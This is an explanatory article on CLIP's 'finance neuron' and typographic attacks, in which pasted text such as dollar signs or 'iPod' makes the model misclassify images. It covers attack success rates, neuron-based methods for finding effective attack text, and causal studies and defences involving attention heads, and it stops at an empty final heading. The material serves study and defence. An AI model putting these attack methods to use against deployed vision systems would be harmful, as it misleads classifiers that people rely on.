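# CLIP's finance neuron and the dollar-sign typographic attack

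## How CLIP classifies images and how it came to read

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that matches pictures with text. OpenAI announced it in January 2021. Given a picture and several written descriptions, CLIP scores how well each description fits, and people can use those scores to sort images into categories. In March 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues) described the units inside several versions of the model. One of them, the finance neuron, responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and pasting dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle makes the model label it a piggy bank.

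### Training on captions

Most image classifiers before CLIP learned from pictures that people had sorted by hand. According to OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement, more than 25,000 workers annotated 14 million images for ImageNet, the best-known collection. A network trained on the usual ImageNet task can name only 1,000 categories.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used captions in place of hand-made labels. They gathered 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, and trained two networks together. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. The similarity of the two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

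Training runs in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch the computer compares every image with every caption, which gives more than a billion similarities, and only 32,768 of those belong to true pairs. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is for image i:

loss = −log [ exp(k · s_ii) / Σ_j exp(k · s_ij) ]

Here s_ij is the similarity of image i to caption j, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and k is a scaling factor that changes during training. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption, so the loss falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. The same calculation is done from each caption to all the images, and training uses the average of the two losses. The loss is called contrastive because it depends only on how well a caption fits its image relative to the other 32,767 captions.

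OpenAI first tried a network that generated image captions. In small and medium-sized experiments, the contrastive version was 4 to 10 times more efficient at reaching a given accuracy on ImageNet.

### Zero-shot classification

CLIP's training doesn't fix a set of categories, so the user supplies them. Choosing among classes by their written descriptions, with no training on those classes, is called zero-shot classification.

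Suppose the picture shows a poodle and the user wants to know whether it is a poodle, a piggy bank or a pizza. The user writes one caption for each class. The text encoder produces three embeddings, the image encoder produces one, and the computer takes three cosines. It then multiplies them by the scaling factor (100 in this example, the ceiling that Radford and colleagues set) and converts the results into probabilities with the same exponential formula as in training. With invented numbers:

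| Caption | Similarity | Scaled | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a poodle | 0.26 | 26 | 88.0% |
| a photo of a piggy bank | 0.24 | 24 | 11.9% |
| a photo of a pizza | 0.19 | 19 | 0.1% |

CLIP picks "poodle", but its similarity score is only 0.02 higher than the runner-up's. If a change to the picture raised the piggy bank caption's score to 0.27 and left the others alone, the piggy bank would win with about 73%. A high percentage from CLIP therefore reflects a lead over the rival captions, which can be small.

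The list of captions also matters, because the probabilities always add up to 100% and CLIP can't answer "none of these" unless the user writes a caption for it. OpenAI tested CLIP on photographs of faces with options that included race labels and terms such as "criminal" and "animal", and it put about 32.3% of people aged 20 or under into one of the offensive classes. When the researchers added the class "child", the figure fell to about 8.7%, with no change to the model or the photographs.

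### Linear probes

Researchers also use CLIP in a second way, as a source of measurements for a separate classifier. They freeze the image encoder, run labelled pictures through it, record the activations, and fit a simple classifier on top. This classifier is a linear probe. It computes a score for each class c as a weighted sum:

score_c = b_c + Σ_n w_cn · a_n

where a_n is the activation of neuron n, w_cn is the weight that the probe gives that neuron for that class, and b_c is a constant. The labelled pictures determine the weights.

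A zero-shot classifier turns out to have nearly the same form. Goh and colleagues showed that, if one ignores where in the picture things are, the match between an image and a caption is approximately

score = (x · W t) / (|x| |t|)

with x the vector of neuron activations, t the caption's embedding and W a fixed table of numbers inside the model. For a given caption, W t is simply a list of weights, one per neuron. So the user who types "a photo of a piggy bank" is, in effect, writing a linear probe in English. Goh and colleagues call the approximation "somewhat extreme", but it explains why a study of single neurons can bear on both kinds of classifier.

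The zero-shot classifier and the linear probe get their weights from different sources, which affects their accuracy. On ImageNet, the best CLIP model in Radford and colleagues' tests scored 76.2% zero-shot and 85.4% with a linear probe. But part of that gain looks specific to ImageNet, because OpenAI found that the linear probe did no better on average than the zero-shot classifier on seven other datasets meant to test robustness.

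A probe can also be made sparse by penalising its weights during fitting until most of them are zero. Goh and colleagues built a sparse probe for ImageNet that used only three neurons per class on average. The right class was among its top five predictions 56.4% of the time, which was poor by the standards of 2021 but striking for so few inputs. The probe has so few weights that a person can read them all. For instance, neurons for birds counted towards bald eagle, magpie and albatross, and neurons for dogs counted towards Siberian husky and border collie.

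In either classifier, the sum uses only the number a_n, so a printed word that raises a_n as much as a photograph would has the same effect on the score.

### Inside RN50x4

OpenAI trained CLIP models in several sizes and with two kinds of image encoder. Goh and colleagues focused on RN50x4, a mid-sized model whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. A convolutional network slides small filters over a picture, then more filters over the results, so later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns.

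Bocini (2025), in the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, describes how the same model processes an image. The image enters at 288×288 pixels, and by the last convolutional block the network has reduced it to a 9×9 grid. Adjacent cells are 32 pixels apart in the original, though the filters draw on a much wider area around each one. At each of the 81 positions, the block holds 2,560 numbers, one for each channel.

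An attention pooling layer then merges the 81 positions into one. It compares their average with each position and uses the results to set how much each position contributes. Forty attention heads make this comparison in parallel. An ordinary ResNet would weight all positions equally at this step, but with attention pooling a small region can count for more than its share of the picture. A final step reduces the result to the 640 numbers of the image embedding, which CLIP compares with the caption's embedding by cosine similarity.

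A "neuron" in this literature is one of the 2,560 channels in that last block. Each channel is a single filter applied at every position in a picture, which produces a 9×9 map of activations measuring how strongly the filter responds at each position. Bocini takes the largest of the 81 values as the neuron's response to the picture. This layer is a natural one to study because it is the last before the model discards position and mixes the channels.

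### Finding what a neuron responds to

Training doesn't label the channels, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to. The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the model and look at the ones that activate a channel most. OpenAI calls these images "dataset examples" in the post that accompanied the 2021 paper. They are real pictures and easy to judge, but they often contain many things at once, so a viewer may misidentify which one the channel responds to.

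Feature visualization doesn't depend on existing pictures. It starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, which produces a synthetic picture of what activates the neuron. If a neuron responds to several things, the procedure tends to jumble them or show only one, so Goh and colleagues devised a variant that steers the picture towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text.

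The third method matters most for the dollar-sign case. Goh and colleagues rendered English words as images and ranked the words by how strongly each neuron responded. Because the images contain only letters, this test shows whether a neuron that responds to an object also responds to the object's name.

All three favour a neuron's strongest responses, and its weaker ones can differ in kind. The team sampled images at every level of activation for a few neurons and had a person sort them without seeing the activations. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, more than 90% of the images in the highest range were related to him. A short label such as "Africa" would leave out much of what another neuron responded to. This neuron, for part of Africa, responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its middling responses, which were far more common, mainly tracked the apparent ethnicity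 of people in the picture.

Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last layer and judged 76% interpretable, with a margin of about 12 points either way. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. Not every concept has its own neuron. OpenAI noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination of neurons, such as "California" plus "city", that would explain it.

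### The human precedent

The team borrowed the term "multimodal neuron" from neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. The patients looked at pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. One unit in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fired at photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. It also fired at pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not at pictures of other people in that role.

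Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and only eight of those responded both to a person and to that person's name. The researchers also warned against concluding that one neuron stands for one concept, because some units responded to two people and half an hour of testing covers only a tiny part of what a cell might respond to. More recently, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found 86 units that responded to both a picture and its written name, out of 314 that responded to exactly one picture.

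Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that behave similarly. Their Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of the costumed hero, comic-book drawings of him and the word "spider". They contrast it with a face detector in an older image network, which responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. The CLIP units resemble neurons in the brain in what they respond to, but this is little evidence that they work the same way. Goh and colleagues preferred to think of them as topic detectors, which respond most to one subject and more weakly to whatever tends to accompany it.

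### How CLIP came to read

CLIP learned to read, though no one set out to teach it, because reading helped it match images to their captions. If a batch contains photographs of two near-identical shopfronts, captioned "Rosa's Pizza" and "Rosa's Books", an encoder that ignores the signs can only guess which caption goes with which, while one that picks up even part of the lettering can lower the loss. Reading helps in the same way with posters, book covers, product photographs and memes. The loss does not distinguish between recognising a thing and reading its name.

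*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) supports this account, attributing CLIP's ability to read to captions that repeat words visible in the image. But its evidence comes from LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion image-text pairs, rather than the data OpenAI used. The makers of LAION-2B also filtered it with OpenAI's CLIP models. If those models already favoured captions that match printed words, the filter would have left a higher proportion of such captions than the open web has.

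Radford and colleagues noticed a primitive ability to recognise characters early in CLIP's development, and it improved as the project went on. They measured it on the largest model, not RN50x4, and the results were uneven. Zero-shot, the model identified 90.0% of single words cropped from photographs, but only 51.0% of house numbers in street scenes. It scored 88% on handwritten digits, below both humans (99.75%) and a simple classifier fitted to the raw pixels.

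In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the model picks up meaning as well as letters. They rendered sentences from film reviews as images and fitted a linear probe to tell favourable from unfavourable ones. The probe scored 80.5%, about the same as a basic language method given the actual text. Goh and colleagues found that RN50x4 also picks up the meaning of single words. The words whose images produced activations most like those for "Xbox" included "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation", which are related to it in subject but share hardly any of its spelling. The list for "France" included both "Paris", which is related in meaning, and "Francis", which is spelled similarly. This ability was mostly limited to the Latin alphabet. Images of Arabic or Chinese writing activated neurons for the matching region of the world, but the team found no case in which the model responded to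 what the words meant.

According to the contributor notes in Goh and colleagues' paper, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that the model was learning to read. Once it was clear that CLIP was using text in pictures to classify them, Radford proposed research on typographic attacks, in which someone adds readable text to an image or object so that the model misclassifies it.

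## The finance neuron and the dollar-sign attack, March 2021

Goh and colleagues took up Radford's proposal and looked for short texts that would change CLIP's answer on many pictures. They found some by trying class names, and found the dollar signs by looking inside the model, where one neuron responded to money in several forms.

### Unit 1330

The finance neuron is channel 1330 of the 2,560 in the last convolutional block of RN50x4. It responds to piggy banks, and Goh and colleagues found that it also responds to the words "price" and "cheap" and to the dollar sign. In the post published with the paper, OpenAI calls it the finance neuron and lists "$$$" among the things that activate it.

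The name "finance neuron" is approximate. "Price" and "cheap" are associated more with shops and advertisements than with banking, so "money" would fit the reported responses at least as well. The 2021 paper also says little about the neuron's weaker responses, because the team sorted images at every level of activation for only a few neurons, and this was not one of them. Another neuron seems to represent waste, since it responds to waste containers and to "trash", "waste" and "garbage", but it also responds to necklaces.

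A single channel may respond to such different things because CLIP was trained on captions. People probably often write about saving or money when they post a picture of a piggy bank or a price tag, so a channel that responds to both helps the image encoder match each picture to its caption. Goh and colleagues argue more generally that language models learn broad topics, so an image encoder that has to agree with one will tend to develop visual counterparts of those topics.

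### How dollar signs add up to a piggy bank

The sparse probe from the previous section, which uses about three neurons per class, gives the simplest view of how CLIP's neurons support the label "piggy bank". The technology site Gizmodo reported that the class came out as a combination of two neurons, "finance" and "dolls, toys". This is a sensible description, since a piggy bank is a toy-like object related to money. But the probe adds the neurons' contributions together, so a large enough finance term will make the total high even when the image contains no toy.

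The same is true of zero-shot classification, to the extent that the approximate formula given earlier holds, because its score is also a weighted sum over neurons, divided by the lengths |x| and |t|. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the image encoder had only three neurons of interest and that one more entry stood for all the others:

| Neuron | Activation, plain photograph | Activation, with dollar signs | Weight for "poodle" | Weight for "piggy bank" |
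|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 0 |
| finance | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| dolls, toys | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| everything else | 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For the plain photograph, the sum is 0.60 + 0.05 + 2.00 = 2.65 for "poodle" and 0.15 + 2.00 = 2.15 for "piggy bank". The length of the activation vector, |x|, is about 10.5. If |t| is 1 for both captions, the scores are 0.253 and 0.205, so "poodle" is clearly the better match.

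The dollar signs raise the finance activation from 0 to 4. This adds 0.80 to the sum for "piggy bank", which becomes 2.95, and nothing to the sum for "poodle". The vector is now slightly longer, about 11.2, so the scores are 0.263 for "piggy bank" and 0.236 for "poodle". With a scaling factor of 100 and only these two captions to choose from, the probability of "piggy bank" rises from under 1% to about 94%.

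In this example, the dog neuron is as active as before, so CLIP still detects the dog. It gives the wrong answer because the finance neuron now adds more to one caption's score than the dog neuron adds to the other's. The answer changes once the finance activation passes 2.5. Dividing by |x| cannot prevent this, since it shrinks both scores by the same factor.

Text added to a real photograph covers part of the picture and changes many of the 2,560 channels at once, including some that respond to lettering in general. OpenAI wrote that "forcing the finance neuron to fire" makes the model mistake a dog for a piggy bank, but in these demonstrations the researchers added dollar signs, which does not by itself show that unit 1330 is responsible for the error. Later experiments examined that question.

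### The poodle and the apple

The best-known picture shows a standard poodle with dollar signs pasted over it. Vice described the signs at the time as crude and set in the Impact typeface. OpenAI also pasted dollar signs over pictures of a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and a vaulted ceiling, and CLIP labelled every one a piggy bank. These subjects have almost nothing in common, so the shared label must have come from the dollar signs.

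In a second demonstration, the researchers stuck handwritten paper labels on a Granny Smith apple. When the label read "iPod", CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Gizmodo noted that the model was more confident in this answer than in its correct classification of the unlabelled apple.

Goh and colleagues also made printed versions of the attack, repeating a word eight times across each picture. CLIP gave a picture of a meerkat overlaid with "iPod" a 95.5% probability of being an iPod and a 0.2% probability of being a meerkat. It gave a chihuahua overlaid with "pizza" an 83.7% probability of being a pizza. The chihuahua was an easy target, since CLIP had given the right breed only 17.5% before the attack and miniature pinscher 14.3%.

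Before the attack, all the leading classes for that picture were breeds of dog. Afterwards, pretzel came second, and broccoli and hot dog also entered the list, each with a percent or two at most. The word "pizza" seems to have raised the scores of food classes in general as well as pizza. This would be expected if the text acts partly through neurons that respond to topics, but a single picture is weak evidence.

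Classifying the apple as an iPod and classifying the poodle as a piggy bank are different kinds of mistake. "iPod" is the name of one of the classes. A person captioning a photograph of an apple with a large "iPod" sign on it might well mention the iPod, so training on captions may favour that answer. The dollar signs don't spell a word or name a class. To get from them to a piggy bank, CLIP has to connect the symbol with money and money with the object, which no human captioner would do with a poodle in the picture.

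Most early typographic attacks relied on text that matches the target class, but the 2021 paper also used dollar signs for a piggy bank and "meow" for a Siamese cat. Later writers have sometimes overlooked this difference. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, for example, describes earlier typographic attacks as relying solely on matching text.

Within weeks of the original paper, Noever and Noever (2021) tried many more such variations in *Reading Isn't Believing*. They wrote "bee" over a Granny Smith apple, and in one case CLIP called it a bee with more than 98% confidence. When they wrote "beetle", which was not among their class names, CLIP again answered "bee". On a picture with spider-web decoration, the word "web" produced "web site". CLIP apparently picks the nearest available class when the text doesn't match one exactly.

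Some of Noever and Noever's attacks failed or only partly worked. Writing "bag" on a picture of a purse did not change CLIP's answer from "purse", but writing "sleeping bag" or "punching bag", both of which were classes, did. A small "bike" on a picture of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its first choice, while "mountain bike" in larger letters succeeded. "Meat loaf" worked on an empty crossword grid but had to be much bigger when other words filled the background. Noever and Noever made each picture by hand and reported no success rates, so their examples show that these attacks can work but not how often.

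### How often the attack works

Goh and colleagues tested the attack automatically on 1,000 pictures from the ImageNet validation set, which is reserved for testing. A program printed the attack text on each picture at the same eight arbitrarily chosen positions and in the same style of lettering. An attack counted as a success if it changed the model's first choice to the target class. Without added text, the model classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly.

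These are the results for four of the attacks. The last column is the 95% margin of sampling error for a test on 1,000 pictures.

| Text | Target class | How the team found it | Pixel cover | Success rate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | inspecting neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% | ±1.3 |
| shark | great white shark | searching class names | 8.33% | 62.2% | ±3.0 |
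| meow | Siamese cat | inspecting neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% | ±3.1 |
| $$$ | piggy bank | inspecting neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% | ±3.0 |

The dollar signs caused CLIP to classify about 364 of the 1,000 pictures as piggy banks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with 50 validation pictures each, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one real piggy bank. Pixel cover is the share of pixels that the text changes by any amount. At RN50x4's input size of 288×288, a pixel cover of 6.99% is about 5,800 pixels, or about 725 for each of the eight copies, roughly the area of a square 27 pixels wide.

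The dollar-sign attack, the most famous typographic attack on CLIP, is the weakest of these four, by more than sampling error can explain. The poodle, the chainsaw and the other examples demonstrate what the attack can do, but it failed on almost two pictures in three. The 36.4% success rate counts only pictures that the model classified as piggy banks, so the dollar signs may have changed the model's answer more often by pushing other pictures into a third class.

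The dollar signs may have done worse than the other three attacks because they point less directly to one class. "Trash" is close to a synonym for the contents of a waste container. A dollar sign suggests money, and ImageNet also has classes for cash machines and slot machines, so some of the attack's effect may have gone to those classes instead of the target. The dollar signs also cover the fewest pixels, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference, because "trash" covers only slightly more and succeeds nearly every time. How the team found the text doesn't explain it either, because inspecting neurons produced both the best and the worst of the four attacks. Four attacks are too few to decide between explanations like these.

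The figures are also of little use for predicting how well an arbitrary word would work, because the team selected the words for the class-name attacks by their success. They searched all of ImageNet's class names for short ones that worked, and chose "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library". They reported a 97% success rate for their most successful attacks, which changed around 7% of pixels. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) builds on the finding that success depends on the text, and uses the term "attack text effectiveness" for a text's average success over a set of images. It argues that an attacker should also consider how similar the text is to the particular image.

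The success rates are for a linear probe, but it can't have been the sparse probe in which "piggy bank" meant "finance" plus "dolls, toys". The sparse probe was far less accurate than the classifier in the attack test, which got 74.2% right. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, RN50x4 scored 78.2% on ImageNet with a full linear probe and 65.8% zero-shot. The gap between 74.2% and 78.2% is a little too large for sampling error alone, so the attacked classifier was probably not identical to that full probe. Still, it must have used many more neurons than the sparse probe, so the 36.4% figure is not a measurement of the simple two-neuron account. According to the paper's contributor notes, Chelsea Voss tested the attacks on both linear probes and the zero-shot classifier and confirmed that they were real.

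### Adversarial patches and the Stroop effect

Researchers had known for years that small changes to an image can mislead a neural network. In many classic attacks, a computer calculates a change too faint for people to notice. Goh and colleagues compared their typographic attack with two more visible kinds. An adversarial patch is a sticker with a computed pattern that makes a network classify an image as something else, such as a toaster. Physical adversarial examples are whole objects, such as a 3D-printed turtle that a network classifies as a rifle from every angle. The team considered its success rates competitive with those published for adversarial patches, although the patches had targeted a different model.

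Goh and colleagues considered typographic attacks both weaker and stronger than these methods. They are weaker because they only work on models with multimodal neurons. Noever and Noever tested ResNeXt, an ordinary image classifier, alongside CLIP. For a picture of the word "web", ResNeXt's output included classes such as "sunglass" and "loupe" with low confidence, presumably because of the shapes of the letters. Typographic attacks are stronger because the attacker needs only a pen, with no program or access to the model. Goh and colleagues remarked that a six-year-old could carry one out. Finding an attack can require more than carrying it out, however. Anyone might think of writing "iPod" on an apple, but Goh's team found the dollar-sign attack by examining the neurons of a model whose internals they could access.

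OpenAI discussed the weakness under the heading "Fallacies of abstraction". It said that CLIP's neurons "generalize across the literal and the iconic", which is a source of both strength and error. A neuron that responds to money in many forms helps CLIP recognise a piggy bank in a photograph or a cartoon, but it also lets a symbol stand in for the object. OpenAI warned that the same over-generalisation could take subtler forms than text on a picture. The dollar-sign attack illustrates this over-generalisation better than the apple example does, because reading a label requires hardly any abstraction.

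Goh and colleagues also compared CLIP with people, using the Stroop effect. In this effect, which J. R. Stroop described in 1935, people name the colour of ink more slowly and make more mistakes when the letters spell a different colour, such as the word "red" printed in blue. The researchers gave CLIP pictures of this kind and had it classify them by colour, zero-shot. People can take longer over the difficult cases and mostly get them right, but CLIP cannot slow down, and its error rate was very high.

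The resemblance is limited because a person in a Stroop experiment knows to name the ink colour and ignore the word, while CLIP receives a picture and a list of candidate captions. A caption that mentions red can fit a picture of the word "red" whatever colour the letters are. Some of CLIP's errors may come from this ambiguity rather than from anything like the interference people experience.

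## Does the neuron cause the error? Tests from 2021 to 2026

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* uses the phrase "forcing the finance neuron to fire", which makes the causal claim that dollar signs lead CLIP to mistake a poodle for a piggy bank by activating unit 1330. If so, switching the unit off should remove the error. The 2021 experiments made the claim plausible but did not test it.

### What the 2021 evidence leaves open

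Unit 1330 responds to dollar signs, and the sparse probe gives weight to a finance neuron for the class "piggy bank". Goh and colleagues also found the attack text by inspecting neurons, so the neuron's responses correctly predicted text that would fool the model. But all of this would also be true if dozens of channels responded to dollar signs and the finance neuron contributed only a small part of the change in score.

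The "trash" attack gives some reason to suspect that other channels matter. The team found it through a neuron that responds to both waste containers and necklaces, and ImageNet has a class for necklaces. Yet under the attack, the probe classified 95.4% of the pictures as waste containers, so other channels probably helped to separate the two classes. Alternatively, the probe may give this neuron little weight for necklaces.

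The team did test causation on a different group of neurons. They used the approximate formula for zero-shot scores to find which neurons contribute to captions about emotions. "Jealous", for instance, came out as a "success" neuron plus a "grumpy" neuron. They then ran CLIP on a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion, and confirmed that the score for the matching word went up. So these neurons can raise a caption's score when little else is active. A photograph of a poodle activates many other channels, so the same intervention may not be enough to change CLIP's answer there.

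The missing test is an ablation, which sets a neuron's output to zero, or to its average over many images, to see what depends on it. A researcher would print the dollar signs on 1,000 ImageNet pictures as before, set unit 1330 to zero at all 81 positions, and count how many of the roughly 364 piggy-bank errors remain. Repeating this with randomly chosen channels would show how much ablating any one channel changes the count. But many random channels would be almost inactive on these pictures, so a fairer comparison would include channels that dollar signs activate about as strongly as they activate unit 1330.

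If suppressing unit 1330 removed nearly all the errors, and suppressing any other channel did not, OpenAI's wording would be accurate. If 300 of the errors remained, the neuron would be a minor contributor. It would also help to run the reverse experiment, raising unit 1330 on plain photographs to the level that dollar signs produce and counting how many CLIP then labels as piggy banks.

No published study appears to have run either test on unit 1330, although OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4 in March 2021 and the tests need little computation. The method is older than CLIP. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes an experiment in which researchers set twenty units of an image generator to zero, which removed more than half of the tree pixels from its pictures.

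### Separate inputs for words and pictures

A neuron that responds to both a word and an object doesn't necessarily contain a single detector for the idea they share. In RN50, a smaller CLIP model than RN50x4, each of the 2,048 channels in the last layer is the sum of two inputs. One comes from the last convolution. The other is the same channel from the previous block, which a shortcut carries past the convolutions unchanged.

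One of these channels responds to the word "you" and to bloody wounds. Its shortcut input responds to "you", and its convolution input responds mainly to wounds. A second channel responds to hats and to words including "cap" and "savage". Its shortcut input responds to ordinary hats, and its convolution input responds to hats, trucks and swear words.

If unit 1330 worked this way, someone could in principle block its response to dollar signs and keep its response to piggy banks. But such mixing seems uncommon this late in RN50. In about 86% of the last-layer channels, the shortcut supplied more than 90% of the input, and in the "you" channel it supplied 99.66%. These percentages come from synthetic images that strongly activate each channel, so they may understate what the convolution adds on ordinary photographs.

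### Predicting errors from shared neurons

Most later work on causes has used vision transformers, the image encoders in most newer CLIP-type models. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a vector for each one, plus an extra vector called the class token. The final value of the class token becomes the image embedding. Attention heads move information between these vectors. Other layers process each vector separately, and researchers call the hidden units of those layers neurons.

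Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied such neurons, mainly in OpenAI's ViT-B-32 model. They warned that ablating a single neuron reveals little, because many neurons encode the same concept and the others make up for the missing one. They instead calculated a neuron's second-order effect, the part of its influence that passes through later attention heads and then goes straight to the output:

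effect = Σ_h Σ_i (p_i · a_hi) · (P V_h w)

Here p_i is the neuron's activation at patch i, and a_hi is head h's attention to that patch when it updates the class token. The vector w is what the neuron adds to a patch when it is active. The head applies the matrix V_h, and the final projection applies the matrix P. Both matrices are fixed, and only the first bracket depends on the picture.

Gandelsman and colleagues compared the two approaches on all the neurons of layer 9. The model classified 52.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly when they replaced the neurons' activations with averages, but only 29.6% when they replaced just the second-order effects, even though this removes less. They attribute the difference to self-repair, meaning that later layers can adjust to a missing activation but not to a contribution subtracted at the output. Self-repair should be a smaller problem for unit 1330,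 because only the attention pooling layer comes after it, but other channels in the same block could still duplicate its information.

Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of images. For the rest, the researchers could replace the effect with its average and lose little accuracy. If the finance neuron is similar, ablating it would hardly change CLIP's overall ImageNet score, so the missing test of whether it causes the error would have to use pictures with dollar signs on them.

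The researchers also used neurons to find new ways to mislead CLIP. They approximated each neuron's effect by a single direction in the space that images and captions share, then described that direction with a few words. One neuron's list included both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car. To make pictures of dogs that CLIP would call deer, they selected the 100 neurons that best separated the captions for dog and deer and collected the words most associated with those neurons. A language model described scenes that combined a dog with some of those words but contained no deer, and an image generator drew them.

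This generalises the dollar-sign trick by adding objects that share neurons with the wrong class, so the picture needs no writing. In a choice between two classes, CLIP misclassified 22.7% of dog pictures, compared with 0.3% when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs, the rate was between 5.3% and 8.0%, compared with 0% to 1.3% for random neurons. In one case, words chosen only for their similarity to the target caption worked nearly as well as the neuron method. CLIP classified 5.0% of bird pictures as frogs with these words and 8.0% with the neuron method, and variation between runs could explain the difference. Overall, the associations of the chosen neurons predict CLIP's mistakes, but as with the dollar signs, these results don't show whether the mistakes would disappear without those neurons.

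### Interventions on ten neurons in RN50x4

The closest thing to the missing test is in Bocini's thesis, which intervened on ten channels in the same layer of RN50x4 as the finance neuron. The finance neuron was not among them. The ten included neurons for Donald Trump, sailboats, mushrooms and the Arabic alphabet. For pictures of each neuron's concept, Bocini multiplied the neuron's activations by 0 in one run and by 2 in another, and measured how far the image embedding moved:

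shift = |E_new − E| / |E|

where E is the original embedding and E_new is the embedding after the intervention. The causal score is 1 − exp(−s), with s the average shift over both interventions, so it runs from 0 for no effect towards 1.

All ten neurons separated their concept from other pictures almost perfectly, with selectivity scores of at least 0.999. Their causal scores ranged from 0.084 for mushrooms to 0.310 for fashion models, which correspond to average shifts of about 9% and 37% of the embedding's length. Two neurons can therefore be equally good detectors and differ fourfold in how much they move the output. (The caption to these results describes the Arabic neuron as having "zero causality", but its listed score is 0.207, slightly above the average of the ten.)

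These are large shifts for one channel out of 2,560, and they make it more plausible that a single neuron could change a close decision. But Bocini measured how far the embedding moved, not how often the label changed. Whether a shift reorders the captions depends on its direction as well as its size. The pictures also showed the neuron's own concept, without misleading text. Because Bocini chose all ten neurons for their selectivity, the scores don't show how far an ordinary channel would move the embedding.

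### Attention heads that carry text

The causal evidence about attention heads is much firmer. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied OpenCLIP models, open reproductions of CLIP with vision transformers. They printed a wrong class name at a random place on each picture and trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to name the object and one to name the printed word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. At the final layer, the word probe identified more than 99% of the printed words.

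To find the source of that rise, the researchers measured how much of each head's attention fell on patches with text. A few heads, all in the second half of the layers, scored exceptionally high, and the word probe improved quickly only after the layers containing them. The top-scoring head in the smallest model, ViT-B, also attended more to the picture when ordinary photographs contained watermarks or copyright tags.

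To test causation, Hufe and colleagues directly changed how the class token in these heads divided its attention between itself and the image patches. A head that attends only to the class token brings in nothing from the picture. The attack text had less influence on the answer as they raised the class token's share of attention, and more as they lowered it.

For the defence itself, they ranked the heads by text score and switched them off one at a time, for the class token only. They kept a head off if this improved accuracy on attacked pictures, and stopped before accuracy on clean pictures fell by a full percentage point. The procedure never removed more than 10.1% of a model's heads. These are the results for the ViT-L model:

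| Test set | Misleading text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | yes | 54.40% | 71.00% |
| PAINT | yes | 61.81% | 76.36% |
| Disentangling | yes | 50.56% | 60.56% |
| ImageNet-100 | no | 79.76% | 79.52% |
| Food-101 | no | 90.48% | 89.31% |
| Aircraft | no | 36.36% | 34.62% |

Added text lowered the accuracy of a medical model for classifying skin lesions by up to 22%, and the same method recovered up to 19.3%. Hufe and colleagues believe their work was the first to address typographic attacks on CLIP through causal interventions, which is consistent with the absence of any earlier test on the finance neuron.

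Their procedure needs labelled pictures and many rounds of evaluation. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found text-carrying heads without either. They drew random directions in the space of each head's output, on the theory that some would happen to line up with a concept such as lettering. For each direction they calculated how the output would respond to slightly more attention on patch j:

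response = A_j (V_j − F)

where A_j is the head's attention on patch j after the softmax (the step that turns raw scores into shares adding up to 1), V_j is how strongly the patch points in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all patches. The formula gives the response to a small increase in the patch's raw score. A patch gets a high value if the head already attends to it and it carries more of the direction than average. The researchers picked out heads whose high values fell mainly on text. The search took 1,280 pictures and less than a minute for each model.

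In the ViT-H model, Liu and colleagues' default setting selected 15 heads. Making these heads attend only to the class token raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to about 76% and cut the share of pictures the model labelled with the misleading word from 42.0% to about 15%. A stricter setting selected only four heads and still achieved more than half of that reduction, cutting the share to 27.1%. Accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures stayed between 83.2% and 83.9% across the settings they compared.

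The same approach did much less for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. On questions about pictures with misleading words, accuracy rose from 70.11% to 71.69% for Qwen3-VL-8B and by 0.01 percentage points for InternVL3.5-14B. These models generally use the vectors for all the image patches, so the words in the picture can affect the answer in more ways.

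A small set of attention heads therefore causes a large share of typographic errors in vision transformers. Neurons may still play a role, since they help produce the information that heads move. The dollar-sign case also remains open, because RN50x4 has attention heads only in its final pooling layer, and these experiments mostly used text that names a wrong class, which doesn't require the model to connect a symbol with an object.

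### Are single neurons the right unit?

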